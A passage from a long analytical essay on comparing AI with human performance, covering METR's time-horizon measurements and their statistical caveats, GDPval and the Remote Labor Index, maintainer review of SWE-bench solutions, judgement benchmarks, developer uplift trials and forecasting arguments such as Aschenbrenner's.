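METR responded by adding tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgement, where models are still weaker. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly getting better at the skills needed for AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure.

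The new tasks differ from the old ones, so we can't compare results on them directly with Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. This also makes it hard to score predictions. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. We couldn't tell which guess was better from a horizon measured on the new tasks, because the same models might have a longer or shorter horizon on the old kind of task.

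### How a better result can shorten the horizon

Claude Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, there is little data to show at what task length its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate of that length depends heavily on the statistical method.

METR found that solving every task shorter than 15 minutes would have lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so it can allow for the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks only by sloping gently everywhere. Without those failures, the curve would be steeper and would fall to 50% at a shorter task length.

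A few tasks can also change the result. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left these out, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that the model had not trained on these tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that it had memorised them.

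An early critique, *How to game the METR plot*, objects to drawing large conclusions about AGI or the race with China from just 14 tasks. It points out that METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the estimate.

METR's confidence intervals already allow for most of this. METR produces them by repeating the calculation many times with random selections of the tasks. All the alternative figures for Opus 4.6 are within its range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but people quote the 12-hour estimate and forget the range. When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, Kwa said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

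A task's length may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and estimated the relationship from the data instead. Their model predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes.

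So it is much easier for a model's horizon to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI developer could have greatly lengthened a four-minute horizon with fairly modest improvements to the model. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth on the chart, but their result means that equal distances on it don't represent equal amounts of progress.

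### How reliable the human times are

METR's human testers have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa acknowledges that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If METR timed them instead, every task would count as shorter, and every AI would have a shorter time horizon.

METR typically has about four human attempts at each task, but for 29% of tasks it has no usable human time and relies on an expert's estimate. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, where they matter most. In version 1.1, METR had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

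Both the measurements and the estimates are rough. METR found that about 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of the task's true length. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four, so a task that an expert estimates at eight hours could take two.

These errors tend to inflate the time horizon. The tasks that look longest include many whose length METR has overestimated, just as the highest scorers on an exam include many people who got lucky. An AI that solves these tasks gets credit for too many hours. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how far the horizon rose, and worked backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain and that it can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

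Leaving out failed attempts probably biases the results the other way, because it makes tasks look shorter than they are and so makes the AI look less capable. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in 3 and 5 hours, and two give up after 8. METR would use only the successes, whose geometric mean is 3.9 hours. But the other two people would have needed more than 8 hours, so the geometric mean for all four must be more than 5.5. Kwa leaves failures out because people often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task.

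*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, took account of these problems and included the uncertainty about human times in its final results. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and uncertainty about the human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider. If METR's times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 hours or about 28.

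The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours become 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the horizon still doubles just as often.

The doubling time would change if the errors differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler, who didn't have the data to check, suspects that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the long tasks would take an ordinary tester longer than METR's figures, and recent progress would be faster than it looks. Tom Cunningham of METR points out that most of the long tasks have only estimated times, so if the estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

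More human testing would help, but it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

### Where the human and AI curves cross

A 50% success rate is an odd threshold for deciding when AI reaches human level, because people fail METR's tasks too, and more often as the tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing the AI's success rate with the human success rate at each task length. The AI's horizon is then the length at which the two rates are equal, and the AI is more reliable than the people METR tested only on tasks shorter than that.

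By this standard, AI looks much better. METR's testers had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, while GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes in METR's original test. GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers at every task length up to about four and a half hours. The testers' curve implies that they would succeed at only 3% of month-long tasks, so it seems unfair to require an AI to succeed at 50%.

The crossing point is easy to calculate. Write each curve as

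log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t,

with a and b for the AI and a_h and b_h for humans. The curves cross where the right-hand sides are equal, which gives

t = 2^((a − a_h)/(b − b_h)).

The crossing point is very sensitive to small changes in b when the AI and human values are close, because the formula divides by the difference between them. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, b was 0.58, compared with 0.38 for humans, and the curves crossed at 440 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, b was 0.40, only 0.02 above the human value, and the crossing point was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If the difference had been 0.03, the same formula would have given about 58 million minutes, or 110 years.

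The post takes seriously the idea that Opus 4.5 had caught up with METR's testers at every practical task length, though it doesn't treat the 444 billion minutes as a serious measurement. However, METR considers its human success rates too low because the testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks, so the post also tries a stronger human baseline. On METR's curve, people succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks. If properly motivated people would succeed at 50%, the horizon of Opus 4.5 falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes.

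The same model is therefore either better than people at tasks of any length or worse than them at tasks longer than about half an hour, depending on which human success rates it is compared with. METR's curve gives Opus 4.5 about a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour task, which is higher than a human success rate of 22% but lower than one of 50%.

The crossing point addresses a good question, despite its huge swings. Someone who wants to know whether AI is more reliable than people has to know how reliable people are. METR's usual measure avoids the swings because it leaves out human reliability, so it can't be used to make that comparison. The post's conclusion that METR needs better human baselines seems right. Until someone pays people well enough to persevere with a 16-hour task, we won't know which of the two results is closer to the truth.

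The post also calculates that the crossing point had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and that its growth seemed to be speeding up. The crossing-point trend is based on the same weak human data.

### Outside software

AI systems have very different time horizons for different kinds of work, though METR found broadly similar exponential growth when it applied its method to other fields. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software. For tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were bad at seeing. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes on these tasks. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

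These figures are about a year old and surely out of date, but large differences between fields probably remain, so anyone who quotes a time horizon should say what kind of task it is for.

On some sets of tasks, human time may not predict an AI's success at all. OpenAI built a test called SWE-Lancer from paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly indicate how long it takes, but it had no clear relationship with whether the AI succeeded, and Kwa doesn't know why.

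Even within software and research, METR's tasks are more self-contained and have clearer instructions than most work. They also have to be easy to mark automatically, and AI companies can train on any task like that. Kwa thinks this makes it very hard to build a test that doesn't overstate how well models do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

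### Witkin's critique and Kwa's defence

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in Transformer, Nathan Witkin rejects the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of desk workers. Researchers, engineers and businesspeople have shared the chart widely, often to suggest this.

METR also rejects that conclusion, at least when it rests on a time horizon alone. On its own page, METR explains why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs. Kwa goes further and says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. But METR can't control how people use its chart, which has had far more readers than its careful answers to frequently asked questions.

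Kwa defends the trend. The original chart covered tasks that differed in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even large errors hardly affect its slope. For example, the slope is similar whether GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. Going from two seconds to five hours takes about 13 doublings. If the last measurement is wrong by a factor of two, the real number of doublings is 12 or 14, and the doubling time changes by only about 8%.

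This defence works well for the long-run trend but less well for the recent acceleration. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, the horizon rose from about one hour to about 12, which is only 3.6 doublings. An error of a factor of two would change that number by more than a quarter. METR's November update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but much of the argument about AI's near future depends on exactly how fast AI has improved in the last year or two, the period when the measurements are least certain.

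Kwa is also cautious about extending the trend far. An AI that could do everything people can would arguably have an infinite time horizon, so growth should eventually become faster than exponential. Nobody has much data on when or how sharply this will happen, and Kwa notes that different assumptions about it can move a forecast's date for fully automated programming from 2028 to 2050.

### Whether month-long tasks exist

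METR requires a task to be a single piece of work that nobody can trivially split up. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A good example of a single task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

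Cotra doubts that many hard-to-divide tasks take a month. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide between several people. A simple browser game that takes a day is hard to divide too, because the rules of the game keep affecting the graphics and the controls. But a company that wants an online shop can give the checkout to one programmer and the stock system to another, and will probably finish sooner. People nearly always divide projects that take years of work. Cotra suggests that most large software projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". A mathematician's year-long struggle with one hard problem may be an exception.

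If this is right, AI might not need a one-year horizon to do a year-long project. Once it could reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, some AI agents could split the project into pieces and assign them to others. AI agents can also cheaply write far more documentation than any human team would tolerate. By March 2026, agents had already done some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run). The results were imperfect, but better than most people would have expected from the agents' measured horizons.

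Cotra doesn't think dividing long projects into smaller tasks will work completely. Projects go better when everyone involved has a feel for the whole project, which written instructions can't fully capture. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs that understanding might itself be a two-month task.

Most work that takes people months also involves other people, while a person or an AI could do every task in METR's original suite alone. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or only someone who gets none. He says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a human. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* similarly says that most tasks of more than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained, and expects long tasks to get exponentially harder to build and time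 while becoming less informative about AI's real effects.

Cunningham has suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. A hundred-question arithmetic test might take one pupil 50 minutes, but a hundred pupils could do it in 30 seconds by answering one question each. The mathematician's problem might still take most of a year, however many colleagues helped. Team time would therefore distinguish tasks that are long because they have many separate parts from those that are long because each step depends on the one before. But METR would have to hire teams to measure it, and it has struggled to collect enough completion times from individuals.

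## From test results to real work

Real work differs from tests in ways that can make test results overstate what AI can do. Suppose a company asks a designer to make its sign-up page less confusing. Nobody has defined what would count as success. The designer has to find out which customers get confused and why last year's redesign failed, then persuade the lawyers to shorten the terms and conditions. It takes weeks to learn whether more people are signing up, and no program can score how clear the page is. A test of web design would probably leave all of this out. The test-taker would get a detailed description of the page and write the code, and software would check the result within seconds.

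As with the bar exam, researchers can't assume an AI that passes the test also has the skills the test leaves out. One way to check for those skills is to give AI systems whole pieces of professional work and have people judge what they produce.

### Two tests of finished work

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and produced a finished document, slide deck or design for each. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the expert's work with an AI's, without knowing which was which.

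The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, such as animating an advert or drawing up plans for a building. Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
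| Average human time per task | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, slides, spreadsheets | Designs, videos, 3D models, games |
| Best AI at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5 | About 39% | 1.7% |

The GDPval percentages are the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the AI's work or called it a tie. An AI exactly as good as the experts would score slightly above 50%, because ties count in its favour. If graders called a tie 10% of the time, it would score 55%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore a little below parity. OpenAI later reported scores well above parity, with 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

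Taken alone, GDPval suggested in the autumn of 2025 that AI was close to matching professionals, while the Remote Labor Index suggested that it could do almost none of their work. The difference can't be due to better models, because both tested GPT-5.

Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. Language models work best with text, and most GDPval tasks end in a document. Many of the freelance projects require specialist software, and an agent has to watch a video or listen to a recording to notice its faults. The agents often submitted corrupted files or left out part of what the client asked for.

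The size of the projects also affects the score. Suppose a project has ten parts, and the client will reject all of it if any part is bad. An AI that does each part acceptably 70% of the time, independently of the others, will complete only 2.8% of such projects (0.7¹⁰). If it improves to 95% on each part, it will complete 60%. A fairly capable system can therefore score very low on whole projects, and its score can rise quickly once it does the parts reliably. The agents tested in 2025 are also more than a year old, so their 2.5% is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

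Both tests leave out much of what makes work difficult. GDPval's instructions are unusually complete, and when OpenAI removed some of the context, GPT-5 did worse. The Remote Labor Index gives the AI a written brief and excludes projects that require going back and forth with the client, which many freelancers would say is the hardest part of the job.

Human experts judging the same pair of GDPval outputs agreed only 71% of the time, so a single verdict that an AI's legal memo was better is fairly weak evidence. An average over many comparisons can still be informative.

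### Code that passes the tests

Automatic tests cost far less than human reviewers, so most coding benchmarks, including most of METR's tasks, rely on them. In March 2026 METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a study of how well the results of such tests match human reviewers' judgments. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. An AI passes if its code change makes a set of tests succeed.

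METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 changes that AI models had written for three of these projects. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' review than on the tests.

METR also showed maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore counted 68% approval as a score of 100%, so a model would score 50% if maintainers approved 34% of its changes. The 24-point gap already includes this correction.

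Some of the rejected changes didn't properly solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked, but the code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Automatic tests can't detect poor code quality, but it matters a lot to the people who have to maintain the program for years.

METR's comparison is unfair to the models in one respect. They had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer whose change is rejected normally reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. Many of the rejected changes might have needed only a small correction. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. So the study is good evidence that automatic tests overstate how much usable code a model produces on its own, but it doesn't show that models can't write code that maintainers would accept.

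Companies report similar results from their own work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on the tasks in METR's original test, which are easier to check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the in-house time horizons that Naam compared with METR's results: about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, at an 80% success rate.

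These numbers are surprisingly low, but there is no human baseline to compare them with. Employees may well ask an AI for things that nobody could do, or explain them so badly that a colleague would fail too. Naam lists impossible tasks as an objection to the argument and responds to that objection. A company could easily settle it by giving a random sample of the same requests to its staff.

### Tasks that need judgement

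A reviewer can at least run a program to see whether it works. Work such as choosing a research question is much harder to grade, because nobody knows the right answer at the time. METR included a few tasks like this in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, since AI that could automate AI research would have to be good at them.

In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff didn't consider any of them useful. The models had clearly improved, though. METR rated those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Evidently METR can rate a design just above the bar and still not want to use it.

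In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task probably uses the same material as METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which drew on *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). The dataset contains 951 critiques of arguments about ethics, politics, AI safety and other subjects that have no agreed method for finding the answer. People with relevant expertise rated each critique for qualities such as clarity, correctness and how badly it damages the argument. The idea is that people can often agree on whether an objection to utilitarianism is good, even if they may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true.

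One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The raters much preferred a critique of the second premise, namely that calling all her beliefs true means endorsing her moral views.

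Cooper and colleagues measured how often models put two critiques of the same argument in the wrong order, with bigger penalties for worse mistakes. Random guessing had an average penalty of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model in 2025, had 0.080. But one person, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model that disagrees with Cooper loses points even when it is right. A model could also do well without understanding the arguments, because most of the researchers' long critiques are strong and many of the AI-written ones are weak.

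*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the final choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With so few pairs, the 95% margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done hardly better than chance.

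The researchers' preferences may be wrong. *TASTE* measures whether a model chooses the same proposals they would, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which ones produce useful results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar problem. It scores models by how closely their research proposals resemble what human researchers in the same field went on to do, so a model with better ideas than the whole field would get a low score.

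*IdeaTaste* has some evidence that this isn't what happened. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, models were fairly good at finding the directions people were working on but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts then reviewed AI proposals and real papers from 2026 without knowing which was which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. Proposals with ideas found in no human paper did worst, so the models don't seem to have found opportunities that people had missed.

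However, models are very good at one part of research that also requires judgement. In *TasteVal*, a model gets a fixed research problem and decides which experiments to run, while a separate AI writes the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human expert with less than half the computing power (a ratio of 2.3, confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The model can correct a bad guess in this test because it sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next one, whereas in *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* it has to pick a direction without trying anything.

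### Whether the gaps will last

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks like coding, letting the model try many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This works best when a program can check the answer in seconds. It is much less suited to teaching a model to pick research directions, where it may take years to find out whether a choice was good, and people may still disagree afterwards.

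If this explains the gaps, models should have improved fastest on work that is easy to check, and that is roughly what has happened. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths, and warned that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. Cooper and colleagues found that letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference to how well it judged philosophical arguments, with Claude Opus 4.1 doing slightly better and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. Their best guess is that developers mostly train this kind of reasoning on maths and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

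None of this suggests a permanent limit. Developers can pay experts to rate a model's work and then train the model on those ratings, as they already do to make chatbots more helpful. The designs that METR's staff scored got noticeably better within a year. *TasteVal* shows that models can surpass experts at a task that people would once have called a matter of taste.

But "only harder to train on" could still mean a long delay. Expert ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and a model trained on them learns what experts like, which isn't always what works. It may also learn to write proposals that merely sound convincing. This is a reasonable worry, since presentation was the AI proposals' strongest point in *IdeaTaste*. And if success in a field takes five years to show, more computing power won't produce the results any sooner.

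It is too early to extrapolate a trend. METR has only a few judgement tasks. Its researcher Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (quoted in Faisal). *TasteVal* and *TASTE* currently point in opposite directions. The most plausible reading is that AI is catching up quickly on tasks where it can try things and see what happens, and slowly on other tasks.

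Open-ended work also exposes weaknesses that have little to do with taste. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

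### How much faster people work with AI

Another approach is to leave people in charge of the work and measure how much AI helps them. The best-known study is a METR trial from the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

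That result is out of date, since the tools of early 2025 were far weaker, but it is still a useful warning about relying on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is that large.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026 METR reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers the saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is clearly different from zero, but METR thinks the true savings are probably larger than these estimates.

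By then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

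Holding back a few tasks like that can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take four hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 72 hours to 36. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the researchers will find no speed-up.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, which made it hard for them to report how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent AI makes developers materially faster, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

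In November 2026 METR tried a different design, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). All the participants worked on the same problem, making a program for training a language model run faster, and each had eight hours of active working time. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

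Participants in this pilot couldn't hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But because everyone had an AI, the 1.8 figure is the advantage of one model over another. It can't be compared with the 19% slowdown of 2025, which came from comparing AI with no AI. The pilot also covers only one task with an easily measured result, and AI has improved most at that kind of work.

### Why a speed-up isn't parity

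A claim of a speed-up compares a person who has an AI with a person who has a worse one or none, while a claim of human parity compares the AI itself with a person. Either claim can be true without the other.

Suppose an AI can take over a share f of somebody's work and gets it done s times as fast, including the time the person spends checking it. If the person has to do the rest at the old speed, the overall speed-up is

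1/((1 − f) + f/s).

If an AI can do 80% of a job (f = 0.8) ten times as fast as a person (s = 10), the person works about 3.6 times as fast with its help. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the person would work at most five times as fast. The remaining fifth might be the part that takes judgement, and an employer would still need somebody who can do it.

An AI can also match a person's ability at a task and still hardly speed up the work. Suppose it writes code as well as an experienced colleague, but the developer responsible for the project insists on reading every line. If a task used to take an hour and the checking takes 50 minutes, the developer works only 1.2 times as fast. The speed-up would be much larger if the developer learned to trust the AI and checked less, even if the AI's abilities stayed the same.

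The speed-up from AI also depends on which tasks are counted. METR distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people did before they had AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of what they produce. Suppose a researcher would have needed ten hours to build an interactive chart that was worth only one hour of effort, and so never built it. With AI, it takes half an hour. This is a 20-fold speed-up on a new task, but the researcher gets an hour's worth of value from half an hour's work, which is only a twofold gain. The researcher's old tasks may not have become any faster.

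The difference between helping people and replacing them is visible at AI companies. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as "far from substituting for" the company's research scientists and engineers, and says that internal measures didn't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study found in November that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Even if it is, the company could still need nearly all of its researchers, with each getting twice as much done.

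## Arguments that move from human comparisons to dates

AI companies still need nearly all of their researchers, and people want to know how long that will last. Many of the best-known answers come from verbal arguments that start by comparing AI with people and end with a date. Doubtful steps in such an argument are easier to spot when it is written as a numbered list of premises.

### From preschooler to researcher

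In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a book-length essay called *Situational Awareness*. Its first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, compares OpenAI's models to children of different ages. It measures progress in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the training methods. The argument runs as follows:

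1. GPT-2 (2019) was roughly at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) of an elementary-school pupil, and GPT-4 (2023) of a smart high-school student.
2. This improvement came from a roughly 100,000-fold increase in effective compute, together with "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that keep a model from using its abilities.
3. By the end of 2027, effective compute will grow about 100,000-fold again, and developers will remove more obstacles.
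4. An equal increase will produce an equal jump in ability.
5. A jump of that size from a smart high-school student leads to an expert researcher.

Aschenbrenner concludes that it is "strikingly plausible" that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

The labels in the first premise don't fit very well. GPT-2 could barely count to five, but it could write a semi-coherent story about unicorns in the Andes, which is beyond any preschooler. Aschenbrenner chose the label because GPT-2's best results would have been impressive for a child of that age. GPT-4's label rests mainly on exams, where it beat the vast majority of high-school students. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objects that we can trust a typical teenager not to invent court cases for a legal brief or suggest thickening pizza sauce with glue. Aschenbrenner admits that comparing AI with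 human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", but the conclusion depends on the comparison, because the labels are the only basis for predicting what level the next jump will reach.

The labels are also too vague to show whether the steps were equal. By Aschenbrenner's estimates, effective compute grew about 100-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and between 300-fold and 10,000-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the preschooler is four, the elementary-school pupil eight and the high-school student 17, each tenfold increase added two years of age in the first step and 2.3 to 3.6 in the second, so progress sped up. If the elementary-school pupil is 11 instead, each tenfold increase added 3.5 years in the first step and 1.5 to 2.4 in the second, so progress slowed down.

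Aschenbrenner also describes AI as growing up at three times the speed of a child. Going from age four to 17 in four years is about that fast, and another four years at the same speed would bring it to age 30. But most 30-year-olds aren't expert researchers. Children's abilities vary a lot with age, while adults differ mostly in what they have studied and practised. School years are only an ordinal scale, so they can't show how big the next jump would be.

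The premises about causes have proved much more accurate. Aschenbrenner expected large gains from letting models think for millions of tokens per problem instead of a few hundred, which he compared to a person thinking for several months instead of a few minutes. Three months later OpenAI released o1, whose results confirmed that longer thinking produced large gains. It also outscored experts with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, as Aschenbrenner had expected one of the next models to do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software for agents have all kept producing gains.

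In November 2026 the New Yorker's Stephen Witt, quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), listed several of the essay's predictions and wrote that all of them had come true, including that AI would outperform people with PhDs "at intellectual tasks". The claim about PhDs is right for exam questions and many mathematical problems, but it overstates AI's ability at tasks like choosing what to research. *A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a forum post written partly with AI, is more cautious. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fall behind, as clearly wrong.

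The deadline for the main prediction, AI that can do an AI researcher's job, is still a year away. If the prediction comes true, it will be good evidence for Aschenbrenner's reasoning about computing power and unhobbling, but not for his comparisons of models to schoolchildren, since someone who had compared GPT-4 to a brilliant toddler could have drawn the same trend lines and predicted a brilliant teenager.

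### From the village idiot to Einstein

The one-line diagram in Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* suggests a different argument, which Bostrom's view of human minds supports too:

1. The least and most capable people are close together compared with the distance between a chimpanzee and a person.
2. AI moves through the human range about as fast as it moved through the range below.
3. AI will therefore go from the weakest human level to the strongest in a short time.

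The time AI takes to cross a range of intelligence is the width of the range divided by the speed of progress. Suppose GPT-2 was at the level of a chimpanzee and GPT-4, four years later, was at that of the village idiot. If the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is a tenth as long, AI progressing at the same speed should have covered it in about five months, by August 2023, but it clearly didn't.

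AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collected data on how long AI took to cross the human range at particular tasks. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* reports that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The other figures below come from AI Impacts (2020) and its pages on Go and the strategy video game StarCraft.

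| Task | Part of the human range | Time AI took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to world champion | About 40 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to top professional | About 21 years |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

The starting points are rough, though no plausible correction would reduce 30 years to one. For Go, AI Impacts can say only that programs reached beginner level some time before 1987. StarCraft's built-in opponent could see things that a human player couldn't, so it is hard to compare with a beginner. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a follow-up project, found that researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed the average person.

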